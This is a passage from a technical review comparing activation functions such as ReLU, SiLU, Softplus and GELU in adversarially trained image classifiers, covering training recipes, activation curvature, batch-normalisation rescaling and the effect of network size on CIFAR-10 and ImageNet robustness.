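This would account for several of the odd results. In Xie and colleagues' test, SiLU and ELU underfitted the training images, while the sharper Softplus did well. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, ELU and its relatives needed far less weight decay, but Softplus did not. Pang and colleagues don't mention exempting batch normalisation from weight decay in their default settings. If they didn't exempt it, lowering the weight decay would have been the only way to stop the scales from shrinking.

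A result from Gowal and colleagues counts against this explanation. SiLU still came first in their experiments, even though they describe their weight decay as global, which suggests that it also covered the scales and shifts. If so, the effect must depend on something else in the recipe, such as how quickly the scales shrink during training. Measuring the scales in trained SiLU and ReLU networks would be an easy way to check.

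### Two recipes with opposite winners

Under Huang and colleagues' basic recipe, ReLU still beat the smooth functions in most combinations of dataset and network size, even though each function had its own best weight decay and the smooth ones had the batch normalisation exemption. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a longer recipe, the smooth functions started to beat ReLU, SiLU most clearly. They published both sets of results as graphs, which show how the functions rank but not the exact margins.

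| Setting | Basic recipe | Longer recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | TRADES | TRADES |
| Passes through the training set | 100 | 400 |
| Images per update | 128 | 512 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, cut tenfold after 75 and 90 passes | 0.2, cut tenfold two-thirds of the way through |
| Optimiser | gradient descent with momentum | gradient descent with Nesterov momentum |
| Weight averaging | none | running average with decay 0.999 |
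| Attack steps on CIFAR-10 | ten of 2/255 | five of 0.1, then five of 0.01 |

Nesterov momentum is a variant of momentum that estimates where the current momentum will carry the parameters before correcting their course. The attack steps also differ more than they may seem to. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.1 is larger than the whole permitted range of 16/255, or about 0.06. The first five steps then push each value to an edge of the range, and the last five make finer adjustments.

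The longer and shorter recipes both update the network about 39,000 times. With 50,000 training images, the shorter recipe makes 100 passes at 128 images per update, and the longer one makes 400 passes at 512. Each update in the longer recipe uses four times as many images, which makes its gradient less noisy.

Huang and colleagues compared the same functions under both recipes, so their experiment is good evidence that the recipe can determine which function performs best. It doesn't show which part of the recipe is responsible, because the recipes differ in six of the seven rows. SiLU can gain without weight averaging, which is an obvious candidate. It still led by 0.60 points when Gowal and colleagues used neither weight averaging nor large batches in their test without extra data. However, they trained for 200 passes, twice as many as in the basic recipe.

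SiLU may need more training than ReLU before its advantage appears. Its smaller gain under Peng and colleagues' fast ImageNet recipe also suggests this. But Gowal and colleagues also used a different loss and a different way of choosing when to stop, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more training. Nobody seems to have published a proper test, which would start from the basic recipe and change one setting at a time for both ReLU and SiLU.

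For their own network design, Huang and colleagues kept ReLU.

### Does a weak training attack explain the differences?

As the gradient argument predicts, smooth functions have made their largest gains over ReLU in networks trained with one-step PGD (PGD-1). These gains were 9.3 points on ImageNet and 2.3 points for Softplus on CIFAR-10. With PGD-10, the largest gain in the table is 1.45 points.

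One-step training is also unusually fragile on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues trained ReLU networks with different numbers of attack steps:

| Attack steps in training | Robust accuracy without extra data | Robust accuracy with extra data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 51.31% | 58.87% |

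On CIFAR-10, a second PGD step added 14 points without extra data, whereas on ImageNet it added only 0.6 points for Xie and colleagues' ReLU network. A PGD-1 comparison on CIFAR-10 may therefore mainly show which functions still work under a poor training method, rather than which function is best under the usual ten steps.

Xie and colleagues trained with PGD-1 both on CIFAR-10, where SiLU failed, and on ImageNet, where it did best, so a weak attack cannot explain the CIFAR-10 failure. The published tests also don't isolate the effect of attack strength on the other functions. Xie and colleagues tested Softplus on ResNet-18 with PGD-1 training, and Pang and colleagues did so with PGD-10, but they also used different test attacks for their main comparisons, and their other training settings may have differed. Separating these factors would require training several activation functions with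 one, two and ten attack steps under otherwise identical settings.

### Network size

There is better evidence that the advantage over ReLU shrinks in larger networks, at least for Softplus. Pang and colleagues used the same loss, weight decay and attacks for ResNet-18, WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20. Under TRADES, the advantage of Softplus fell from 1.45 points on ResNet-18 to 0.08 on WRN-34-10 and −0.18 on WRN-34-20. With PGD adversarial training, Softplus gained 0.51 points on WRN-34-10 and 0.38 on WRN-34-20, so the advantage also depends on the loss, but both gains were much smaller than the one for ResNet-18.

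Pang and colleagues deduced that smaller networks benefit more from smoothness. In their list of conclusions, they say more narrowly that a smooth function helps more when the network's capacity "is not enough for adversarial training". Smoothness would then partly substitute for size, with no fixed number of parameters above which it stops helping, and even a large network could benefit from it on a harder dataset.

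Xie and colleagues' ImageNet results fit that reading fairly well. SiLU's advantage remained substantial but shrank with network size, from 9.3 points on ResNet-50 to 6.6 on the deeper ResNet-152 and 4.9 on a much larger network that also took larger images.

ResNet-18 differs from the wide networks in design as well as size, so the first drop in Pang and colleagues' results may not be due to capacity alone. Their evidence on size also covers only Softplus, so SiLU may still help large networks on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues found a gain from SiLU on WRN-28-10, which has 36 million parameters, and Huang and colleagues tested a range of sizes under the recipe that favoured SiLU.

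### Extra data

With extra data, SiLU's lead over ReLU in Gowal and colleagues' experiment grew from 0.60 to 1.13 points, and GELU went from level with ReLU to 0.96 points ahead. But Softplus and ELU fell further behind ReLU, so the extra data did not favor smooth functions in general.

When Gowal and colleagues added the images, they also raised the batch size from 128 to 1,024 and cut the number of updates from about 78,000 to 19,500. Their experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of these changes. Huang and colleagues' longer recipe also used larger batches, and SiLU won there without any extra images. Larger batches make gradients less noisy, which might favour SiLU in both cases, but this is only a guess from two recipes that have little else in common.

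### How much could be chance?

Several of the differences on CIFAR-10 are small enough for chance to matter. Gowal and colleagues' ReLU figures are averages over ten runs, with a spread of about a quarter of a point. For each of the other functions, they trained two networks and kept the one that did better on separate validation images. Picking the better of two runs raises the expected score by up to about 0.13 points, so the comparison slightly favors the other functions over ReLU.

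After that correction, SiLU leads ReLU by about 0.47 points without extra data, roughly twice the spread. Gowal and colleagues compared five alternatives with ReLU, so one lead of that size is suggestive at best. The leads of SiLU and GELU with extra data are around four times the spread or a little less, and ELU's deficits are larger still, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The small deficits of GELU and Softplus without extra data could easily be due to chance.

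Pang and colleagues ran one of their TRADES networks, a WRN-34-10 with ReLU, five times and found a spread of only 0.10 points under AutoAttack. If ResNet-18 varies by a similar amount, its gain of 1.45 points from Softplus is real. Their main comparison of activation functions is less certain. ELU and CELU are the same function at α = 1 and almost the same at α = 1.2, where CELU did best on ImageNet, but they differed by 0.71 points in Pang and colleagues' test. Softplus gained about as much over ReLU there. Some of the gap between ELU and CELU may come from the setting of α, but differences of this size between single runs are still weak evidence.

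Huang and colleagues ran each experiment several times with different random seeds, so the reversal between their recipes is less likely to be due to chance.

### Later tests

Recent work has not settled the disagreement. *GmNet* studies gated networks, which multiply the output of an activation function by the output of a second branch. In a gated ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 46.7% with GELU and 45.7% with ReLU, while clean accuracy differed by 0.6 points. The paper attributes the gap to the ReLU network relying more on fine detail in images. This is weak support for GELU because the difference is only one point and the paper reports no AutoAttack result or measure of spread. An activation function may also behave differently inside a gate than in an ordinary network.

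Dang and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, with 66 results from eleven functions, three kinds of training examples and two learning-rate schedules. Most of the alternatives beat ReLU on either clean or robust accuracy, but none beat it on both, and Dang and colleagues concluded that ReLU was still the best choice overall. They measured robustness with the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. Their defence also adds random noise to the test images, which makes a one-step attack even less reliable. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which function would do best under AutoAttack.

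In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to steer a simulated car and counted how often it left the road. The adversarially trained networks with SiLU drove worse than those with the original activation function. The camera images weren't attacked during these drives, so the result reflects how adversarial training harms normal driving and doesn't measure robust accuracy.

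In 2026, Yu and colleagues used AutoAttack, but their main experiments varied the curvature within a family of smooth functions that includes SiLU. Robust accuracy peaked at curvatures between 4 and 10, well above SiLU's 0.5, though they trained only one network for each setting.

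## Which property of an activation function matters?

Smooth functions often perform quite differently from one another, so researchers have looked for a more specific property than smoothness, and most have settled on activation curvature. One group found that low curvature reduces robust overfitting. Another learned the function's shape during training and ended up with fairly high curvature. Yu and colleagues found the peak at a curvature between 4 and 10, which is eight to twenty times that of SiLU.

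These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the groups measured different things. A more basic difficulty is that a network can change the effective curvature of its activation functions by rescaling its parameters, so curvature does not depend on the activation function alone.

### Low curvature and robust overfitting

In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Vasu Singla and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their activation function. They trained with PGD-10 for 200 epochs and held back a tenth of the training images for validation. They then tested with PGD-20 from five random starts and measured the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. A large gap means that much of what the network learned about resisting attacks applies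 only to its training images.

Their functions included Mish, x · tanh(log(1 + eˣ)), and LiSHT, x · tanh(x). The CIFAR-10 results were as follows, with curvatures calculated from the formulas:

| Function | Curvature | Training images, end of training | Test images, end of training | Gap in points | Test images, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.27% | 47.21% | 45.06 | 50.31% |
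| ReLU | unbounded | 82.46% | 49.25% | 33.21 | 51.06% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.45% | 49.31% | 16.14 | 50.15% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.00% | 49.18% | 7.82 | 49.62% |
| SiLU | 0.50 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.24 | 49.41% |

Among the smooth functions, both the gap and robust overfitting were smaller when curvature was lower. The LiSHT network lost 3.10 points of test accuracy between its best point and the end of training, while the ReLU network lost 1.81 and the SiLU network lost 0.50.

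But SiLU's gap was small because its robust accuracy was low on the training images, rather than high on the test images. With early stopping, which most researchers now use, ReLU had the highest robust accuracy and SiLU the lowest. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, SiLU reached 24.29% at the end of training and ReLU 18.81%. Early stopping removed that advantage too, leaving SiLU at 25.82% and ReLU at 25.91%.

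Singla and colleagues also showed that a function need not be smooth to have this effect. They used Leaky ReLU, which has slope 1 for positive inputs and slope k for negative ones. It has no second derivative at zero, so they used the change in slope there, |1 − k|, as an approximate curvature. As k rose from −0.2 to 0.5, the gap fell from 37.73 points to 4.03, while final test accuracy stayed between 48.16% and 49.62%.

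However, |1 − k| measures something different from max|σ''|. Leaky ReLU has a sharp kink at every value of k except 1, where it becomes a straight line. Changing k changes how far the function departs from that line. This suggests a simpler reading of both results, in which nearly linear activation functions limit what a network can fit, including the peculiarities of its training images.

Singla and colleagues gave a different explanation, based on how the network's output curves as the image changes. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the image is

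∇²f(x) = W₁ᵀ · diag(σ''(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) · W₁

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If everything else stays the same, a larger top eigenvalue of this matrix means that a smaller perturbation can change the predicted class. In the trained networks, functions with higher curvature did have larger eigenvalues. But everything else did not stay the same, and the network with the lowest-curvature function was not the most robust. The researchers themselves offered the calculation as an intuition, not a proof.

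A limit on fitting should matter less in a larger network, and wide residual networks trained without early stopping showed some sign of this. SiLU at width 4 did as well as ReLU at width 15, but the two functions performed about equally at the largest widths.

### Letting training choose the shape

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the shape of the function directly. They started with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, fixed the shape before each run, trained with PGD-10 and tested with AutoAttack, repeating each setting three times. Changing the response to negative inputs did not help, and the best setting was ReLU's own zero output. Changing the bend near zero did. They varied the scale α in two families:

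SiLU_α(x) = x / (1 + e^(−αx))

Softplus_α(x) = (1/α) · log(1 + e^(αx))

The curvature is α/2 in the SiLU family and α/4 in the Softplus family. At α = 1, the ordinary SiLU reached about 47.5% and the ordinary Softplus about 44%, both below ReLU's roughly 48%. Both families passed 49% at a larger α, then declined as α grew further and the functions became more like ReLU. Dai and colleagues concluded that "high bounded curvature" helps.

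Their function ReBLU keeps ReLU's kink. It is zero for negative inputs and grows faster than linearly for positive ones. With WRN-28-10 and generated images, it improved on ReLU by only 0.35 points, but this is another sign that smoothness is not essential.

Next, they made α a learned parameter shared by every layer of the network. They also introduced PSSiLU, which has a second learned parameter β:

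PSSiLU(x) = x · (s(αx) − β) / (1 − β), where s(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The parameter β lets the output keep growing in size for very negative inputs. At β = 0 the function is just SiLU_α. The WRN-28-10 results under AutoAttack were:

| Activation function | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy, with six million generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 44.41% | 49.14% |
| SiLU | 48.39% | 55.10% |
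| ReLU | 51.95% | 59.27% |
| SiLU with learned α | 51.92% | 60.37% |
| Softplus with learned α | 52.74% | 60.94% |
| PSSiLU | 51.47% | 61.96% |

With the generated images, a learned scale raised SiLU's robust accuracy by 5.27 points and Softplus's by 11.80, which put both ahead of ReLU. PSSiLU had the highest robust accuracy.

Yet PSSiLU's lead is hard to explain by its shape. In a 2021 preprint of the paper, Dai and colleagues reported that β went to zero during training, which turned PSSiLU back into a scaled SiLU. PSSiLU still beat SiLU with a learned α by 1.59 points on WRN-28-10 and by 3.01 on ResNet-18. The WRN-28-10 gain is larger than the 1.10 points by which SiLU with a learned α beat ReLU. Dai and colleagues suggested that the additional parameter helped training find a better solution, but they used one random seed, so chance may account for some of the gain.

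The results without generated images are less settled. On WRN-28-10, SiLU beat ReLU by 1.53 points in the preprint but trails it by 3.56 in the published version, mainly because ReLU's score rose by about six points. The published text still reports that PSSiLU gains 2.28 points over ReLU in this setting, which matches the preprint's table. In the published table, PSSiLU is 0.48 points behind ReLU.

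### A peak between 4 and 10

Yu and colleagues used the same two families and a third with curvature α, which they obtained by differentiating SiLU_α and multiplying by x. For each family, they trained a ResNet-18 at every whole-number α from 1 to 50 using DAJAT, an adversarial training method with strong data augmentation, and tested each network with AutoAttack.

The three families had quite different curves of robust accuracy against α, but their curves against curvature nearly coincided up to a curvature of about 15. Accuracy rose until the curvature was about 4, stayed near its peak up to about 10 and then declined. The same pattern appeared with WRN-28-10, with two other training methods, including TRADES, and on CIFAR-100.

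At a curvature of 7, all three families beat the standard functions:

| Activation function | Curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
| ReLU | unbounded | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Third family, α = 7 | 7 | 86.08% | 54.49% |
| Softplus, α = 28 | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
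| SiLU, α = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

The table gives Mish's curvature as calculated from its formula, because the 0.362 that Yu and colleagues list appears to be an error.

Rescaling SiLU therefore raised robust accuracy by 6.71 points and clean accuracy by 4.71. The gain over GELU, the best standard function, was 3.10 points. Yu and colleagues chose the curvature of 7 after seeing the whole sweep, while the standard functions had one setting each. This favors the rescaled functions, but probably by less than a point.

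Curvature cannot be the whole explanation, because ELU has a higher curvature than GELU but its robust accuracy was 8.58 points lower. The curves nearly coincide for three closely related families, but functions with other shapes may not follow the same pattern.

### How curvature enters the loss

Yu and colleagues explained the peak through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's parameters. Singla and colleagues instead differentiated the network's output with respect to the image. Large values in the Hessian mean the loss rises steeply when the parameters move slightly away from a minimum. Many researchers associate such sharp minima with poor performance on new data.

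The calculation is short for a network with one hidden layer and squared loss:

zᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ

f = c + Σᵢ vᵢσ(zᵢ)

L = ½(f − y)²

A small change in the weight wᵢⱼ changes zᵢ at the rate xⱼ. This changes the unit's output at the rate σ'(zᵢ)xⱼ and the network's output at the rate vᵢσ'(zᵢ)xⱼ. The first derivative of the loss is therefore

∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = (f − y) · vᵢσ'(zᵢ)xⱼ

Both f − y and σ'(zᵢ) depend on wᵢⱼ, so differentiating again gives two terms:

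∂²L/∂wᵢⱼ² = (vᵢσ'(zᵢ)xⱼ)² + (f − y) · vᵢσ''(zᵢ)xⱼ²

The left term contains only the slope of the activation function. The right term contains its second derivative, multiplied by the prediction error f − y. High curvature can therefore make the Hessian larger, but only while the network makes errors.

The right-hand term also depends on zᵢ, so the maximum of σ'' alone is a poor guide to the term's typical size. In both families above, the slope rises from 0 to 1 overall, so the area under σ'' is always 1. A larger α makes the peak of σ'' higher but also narrower, so zᵢ falls under the peak for fewer images. The average of σ'' over many images therefore need not increase.

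Yu and colleagues extended the formula to deeper networks. For networks with more than two hidden layers, their version leaves out the cross-terms between different paths through the network. The missing terms change the size of the result, but the Hessian still depends linearly on σ''.

### Batch normalisation can absorb the scale

None of these papers gives the following argument about the smooth families, although it takes only a few lines of algebra. In each of the three families, every member is a rescaled copy of the one with α = 1:

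σ_α(x) = σ₁(αx) / α

For SiLU, σ₁(αx) is αx / (1 + e^(−αx)), and dividing by α gives SiLU_α. Differentiating twice gives σ_α''(x) = α · σ₁''(αx), so curvature is proportional to α.

Now take a block in which batch normalisation comes first, then the activation function, then a convolution. Let ẑ be the standardised value in one channel, γ and b the learned scale and shift, and K the convolution's weights for that channel. The channel contributes

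K · σ_α(γẑ + b) = (K/α) · σ₁(αγẑ + αb)

The right-hand side describes a block that uses the ordinary function σ₁, with scale αγ, shift αb and convolution weights K/α. Its output equals the left-hand side's for every input. For example, with α = 14, γ = 1, b = 0 and ẑ = 0.1, the rescaled SiLU gives 0.080. Ordinary SiLU with a scale of 14 gives 1.123, and dividing the next convolution's weights by 14 brings this back to 0.080.

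Applying this change in every block converts the whole network. ResNet-18 adds the shortcut before the activation function, so the shortcut values must also grow by a factor of α. The learned scales can provide that factor, and the final classifier can divide it out.

A network with ordinary SiLU can therefore represent exactly the same functions as the same network with SiLU at α = 14. When two such networks compute the same function, they also give the attacker identical gradients, so Xie and colleagues' smoothness argument cannot explain a difference in robustness between them. Apart from any contribution from chance, the 6.71-point gap in Yu and colleagues' table must arise because training finds different functions in the two cases. Learning α adds no new functions either, so the benefit of learning SiLU's scale has to come from optimisation, although in the preprint Dai and colleagues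 attributed part of the benefit of learned shapes to greater expressive power.

In the published version, Dai and colleagues make the same argument about another function, PReLU+. It multiplies ReLU's output by a learned constant, which the next layer's weights can absorb, so they attribute any difference between PReLU+ and ReLU to optimisation.

GELU is close to SiLU with α = 1.7, so SiLU and GELU networks can represent nearly the same functions. Yet their robust accuracies differ by 3.61 points in Yu and colleagues' table. This may help explain why comparisons between the two functions depend so much on the training recipe.

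The rescaling argument does not apply exactly to every pair of activation functions. A SiLU network can approach a ReLU network but not match it exactly, because ReLU corresponds to an infinite α. Rescaling also cannot turn SiLU into Softplus or ELU into SiLU.

*RCR-AF* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, proposed the function (1/α) · log(1 + e^(−αx)) + x, which equals Softplus_α, and clipped its input to between −c/α and c/α for a constant c. The paper argued that a larger α limits the network's ability to fit arbitrary labels, but the bound behind this argument assumes fixed limits on the sizes of the weights. If the parameters are free to change, batch normalisation and the next layer can absorb α here too, because the function and its clipping range both scale with 1/α.

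### Why the scale still affects training

Two networks can represent the same functions and still learn different ones. Here there are at least three reasons why they might.

An ordinary SiLU network begins training with gently curved units because batch normalisation scales usually start at 1. If the standardised values follow a normal distribution, about 80% of them fall between −1.28 and 1.28, where SiLU's slope rises from 0 to 1. With α = 14, that range shrinks to about ±0.09 and contains only 7% of the values, so most units start out nearly off or nearly linear, as with ReLU. An ordinary SiLU network would have to increase its scales from 1 to 14 to match this.

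Gradient descent also changes the two networks' parameters at different speeds, even if one with SiLU at α = 14 and one with ordinary SiLU and a scale 14 times as large compute the same function. In the second network, the gradient for the scale is 14 times smaller and the same proportional change requires a step 14 times larger, so the scale adjusts 14² = 196 times more slowly. The effect is reversed for the convolution weights, which adjust 196 times faster.

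Weight decay also works against the larger scale. The penalty grows with the square of a parameter, so it is 196 times as large for a scale of 14 as for a scale of 1. Exempting batch normalisation from weight decay, which Huang and colleagues found necessary for smooth functions, removes this penalty but doesn't change where the scale starts or how fast it adjusts.

This may be why learning α helped so much in Dai and colleagues' experiments. When they trained without generated images, α rose from its initial value of 1 to 9.38 in ResNet-18 and 10.90 in WRN-28-10. A single α shared by the whole network receives gradients from every unit, so it can probably change much faster than thousands of separate batch normalisation scales.

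*Geometry, Not Statistics* (Zaied, 2026) measured both scales in a small network trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, with batch normalisation before a SiLU whose scale α was learned. Over 25 epochs, the average α rose from 1 to 3.24, but the effective scale, α multiplied by the batch normalisation scale γ, reached only 2.47 because some of the γ values fell. Looking at α alone would therefore have overstated how sharply the units bent. The results hardly varied across three runs.

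Learned scales also vary widely between networks in ordinary training. *Swish-T* (2024) reports values near 6 for SiLU in some of its networks. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) found values between 0 and 1.5, mostly near 1, in a network for mobile devices. A sharper bend is therefore neither always learned nor specific to adversarial training. Some software libraries switch off the batch normalisation scale by default because ReLU does not need it, but Ramachandran and colleagues warned that this setting is wrong for SiLU.

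One test would be to repeat Yu and colleagues' SiLU run with the batch normalisation scales starting at 14 and exempt from weight decay. If its accuracy rose towards 54.79%, the starting point and weight decay would explain most of the gap. If not, the most likely cause would be the relative speeds of adjustment. With matching changes to the starting values, learning rates and weight decay, the two networks would train identically, apart from the effects of rounding and the small constant in batch normalisation.

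### How strong is the sharpness evidence?

Yu and colleagues' main result is probably broadly right, though the exact limits of 4 and 10 are much less certain than the existence of a peak. With only one network per setting, the difference between two neighbouring points means little. But neighbouring settings partly act as repeats of one another, and chance alone is unlikely to produce the same rise and fall in three families.

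The evidence for their explanation is weaker. They found that the root mean square of the Hessian's diagonal entries was smallest at curvatures between 4 and 10. Robust accuracy was also best in this range, but they measured the Hessian in ResNet-18 networks trained on unaltered images. Such networks fit nearly all of the CIFAR-10 training images, so on those images f − y is close to zero, and so is the term containing σ''. The pattern may therefore come mostly from the other term, which involves only slopes, weights and inputs. Adversarially trained networks would have provided a better test, because they make far more errors on their training examples.

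The measure also depends on which weights are used to represent a given function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed this for ReLU networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant changes the Hessian but not the function the network computes. They proved that this rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue at a minimum arbitrarily large, unless the Hessian there is zero.

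The same problem arises when α changes. Rewriting a network with SiLU at α = 14 as an ordinary SiLU network multiplies the diagonal entries for the convolution weights by 196 and divides those for the batch normalisation scales by 196. Both versions make the same predictions and have the same robust accuracy, but their sharpness scores differ. Differences in score across values of α therefore reflect both the functions the networks learned and how the networks are written.

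*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes multiplying the Hessian measure by the squared size of the weights to cancel the effect of rescaling each layer's weights. Applying such a measure to adversarially trained networks would show whether the best activation curvatures lead to flatter minima.

### Can "low curvature" and "4 to 10" both be right?

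Singla and colleagues' own data largely reconcile the two claims. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SiLU at five different scales, and measured robust accuracy at the end of training:

| Scale α | Curvature | Training images | Test images | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00% | 45.24% | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.24 |
| 2 | 1 | 69.65% | 49.60% | 20.05 |
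| 4 | 2 | 83.00% | 49.92% | 33.08 |
| 10 | 5 | 89.20% | 50.63% | 38.57 |

The lowest curvature gave the smallest gap between training and test accuracy, but also the lowest test accuracy. A curvature of 5, which is within Yu and colleagues' range, gave the highest test accuracy and the largest gap of the five curvatures. As curvature rose from 0.25 to 5, robust accuracy rose by 42.20 points on the training images but only 5.39 on the test images. Lowering curvature this far reduces overfitting, but it also lowers robust accuracy on the test images. With early stopping, SiLU at α = 10 also beat ReLU, by 0.33 points in robust accuracy and 1.24 in clean accuracy.

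Dai and colleagues' results mostly point the same way, though not to exactly the same curvature:

| Source | How the scale was set | Best or learned curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues | Five fixed values of SiLU's α | 5, the highest tested |
| Dai and colleagues | Fixed before training, best α about 5 | about 2.5 for SiLU |
| Dai and colleagues | SiLU's α learned | 4.7 and 5.5 |
| Dai and colleagues | Softplus's α learned | 6.8 and 9.9 |
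| Yu and colleagues | Fixed values of α from 1 to 50 | 4 to 10 |

All four learned curvatures fall between 4 and 10. However, α is trained to reduce the loss on the training images, so its learned value may not give the best robust accuracy on new ones. In the same experiments, training moved the negative slope of PReLU to −0.41 and −0.46, although Dai and colleagues had found that a slope of zero was best. Their fixed-scale runs are the better guide to the best curvature, which for SiLU was somewhat below Yu and colleagues' range.

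There is fairly good evidence that ordinary SiLU often bends too gently on CIFAR-10. All three groups improved it by raising α, although Gowal and colleagues found that ordinary SiLU could beat ReLU without this change. The evidence that a sharper SiLU beats ReLU is less consistent. On ResNet-18, the gain over ReLU was 0.33 points for Singla and colleagues and 3.42 for Yu and colleagues. Dai and colleagues' SiLU with a learned scale gained 1.18 points on ResNet-18 without generated images and 1.53 with them. On WRN-28-10, it gained nothing without generated images and 1.10 points with them.

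The range of 4 to 10 also assumes that batch normalisation scales start at 1 and stay fairly close to it. If they started at 2, half the curvature would give the same initial behaviour. The effective scale αγ is more meaningful because it measures how sharply a unit bends relative to the spread of its inputs. None of the three groups reported it for their adversarially trained networks.

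## Does a larger network gain more robust accuracy than clean accuracy?

Making an adversarially trained network larger usually raises both its robust accuracy and its clean accuracy. Which gains more depends partly on the data and partly on how the gains are measured. In percentage points, the two gains are often about equal. As a share of the smaller network's errors, the gain in clean accuracy is larger in every main comparison below.

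The common saying also mixes up two claims. The claim that adversarial training benefits more from size than ordinary training does is well supported, but the evidence is mixed on whether size helps an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy more than its clean accuracy.

### The early claim that robustness needs capacity

Mądry and colleagues argued that a network needs more capacity to classify images robustly than to classify clean images. In ordinary training, a simple boundary may be enough to separate the images of different classes. Adversarial training has to separate the whole box of permitted changes around each image, so the boundary has to bend around the boxes.

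"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" first tested the effect of network size on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, starting with a tiny convolutional network and repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn the digits from unaltered images, but when trained on adversarial images generated with PGD, they gave every image the same label.

On CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network with a version that had ten times as many channels:

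| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Ten times wider | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| PGD adversarial training | Original | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| PGD adversarial training | Ten times wider | 87.3% | 45.8% |

In the CIFAR-10 experiment behind the best-known claim about capacity and robustness, widening the adversarially trained network added 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points of robust accuracy. The extra width removed 38% of the errors on clean images and 4% of the errors under attack. Robust overfitting, which nobody had described at the time, may have limited the robust gain, since a wider network can fit its training images more closely.

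The table does support the claim about training methods. The same increase in width added 7.9 points of clean accuracy under adversarial training and 2.5 under ordinary training. Size is also no substitute for adversarial training, since the wide network trained only on unaltered images resisted PGD-20 on just 3.5% of images. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that larger language models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training.

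*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported that adversarially trained networks became more robust as they grew from half to twice the normal size, though there were some exceptions under attacks with several steps. At twice the normal size, the networks classified images altered by a one-step attack almost as well as clean ones. This one-step result is weak evidence of robustness, because Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks can learn to recognise those particular alterations and still fail against PGD.

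In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained much deeper residual networks, with up to 638 layers, on ImageNet. They used PGD-30 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the usual size. They tested the networks with a 2,000-step targeted attack, which tries to make the network choose one randomly selected wrong class. This is easier to resist than an attack that succeeds with any wrong class, so the scores are not comparable with the other ImageNet results.

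| Layers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (targeted PGD-2000) |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Xie and Yuille concluded that networks that count as deep in ordinary training are still shallow for adversarial training. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, while the same change under ordinary training raised clean accuracy by only 0.5. But the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy rose by 3.3 points, more than its robust accuracy. From 152 to 638 layers, the gains were 5.1 points clean and 4.5 robust. (The paper's text gives 68.7% clean accuracy for the deepest network, but its full table lists 67.2%.)

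The differences between neighbouring depths are less certain than the overall trend. When only the batch size changed, the 152-layer network's robust accuracy ranged from 41.9% to 43.3%. This 1.4-point range is nearly as large as the largest differences between neighbouring depths in the table (1.6 points).

### Twelve networks on CIFAR-10

Gowal and colleagues ran the most useful controlled comparison. They trained wide residual networks at four depths and three widths with PGD adversarial training, each with and without 500,000 extra images. The networks had these clean accuracies:

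| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 | Width 10, extra data | Width 15, extra data | Width 20, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 84.85% | 86.91% | 86.87% | 90.93% | 91.71% | 91.63% |
| 34 | 86.42% | 86.40% | 87.32% | 91.45% | 91.84% | 92.14% |
| 40 | 86.27% | 86.94% | 86.62% | 91.47% | 91.66% | 91.98% |
| 46 | 85.98% | 86.73% | 87.22% | 91.71% | 91.78% | 92.08% |

Their robust accuracies were:

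| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 | Width 10, extra data | Width 15, extra data | Width 20, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% | 51.79% | 51.78% | 58.41% | 59.81% | 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% | 51.12% | 52.91% | 58.52% | 59.61% | 60.90% |
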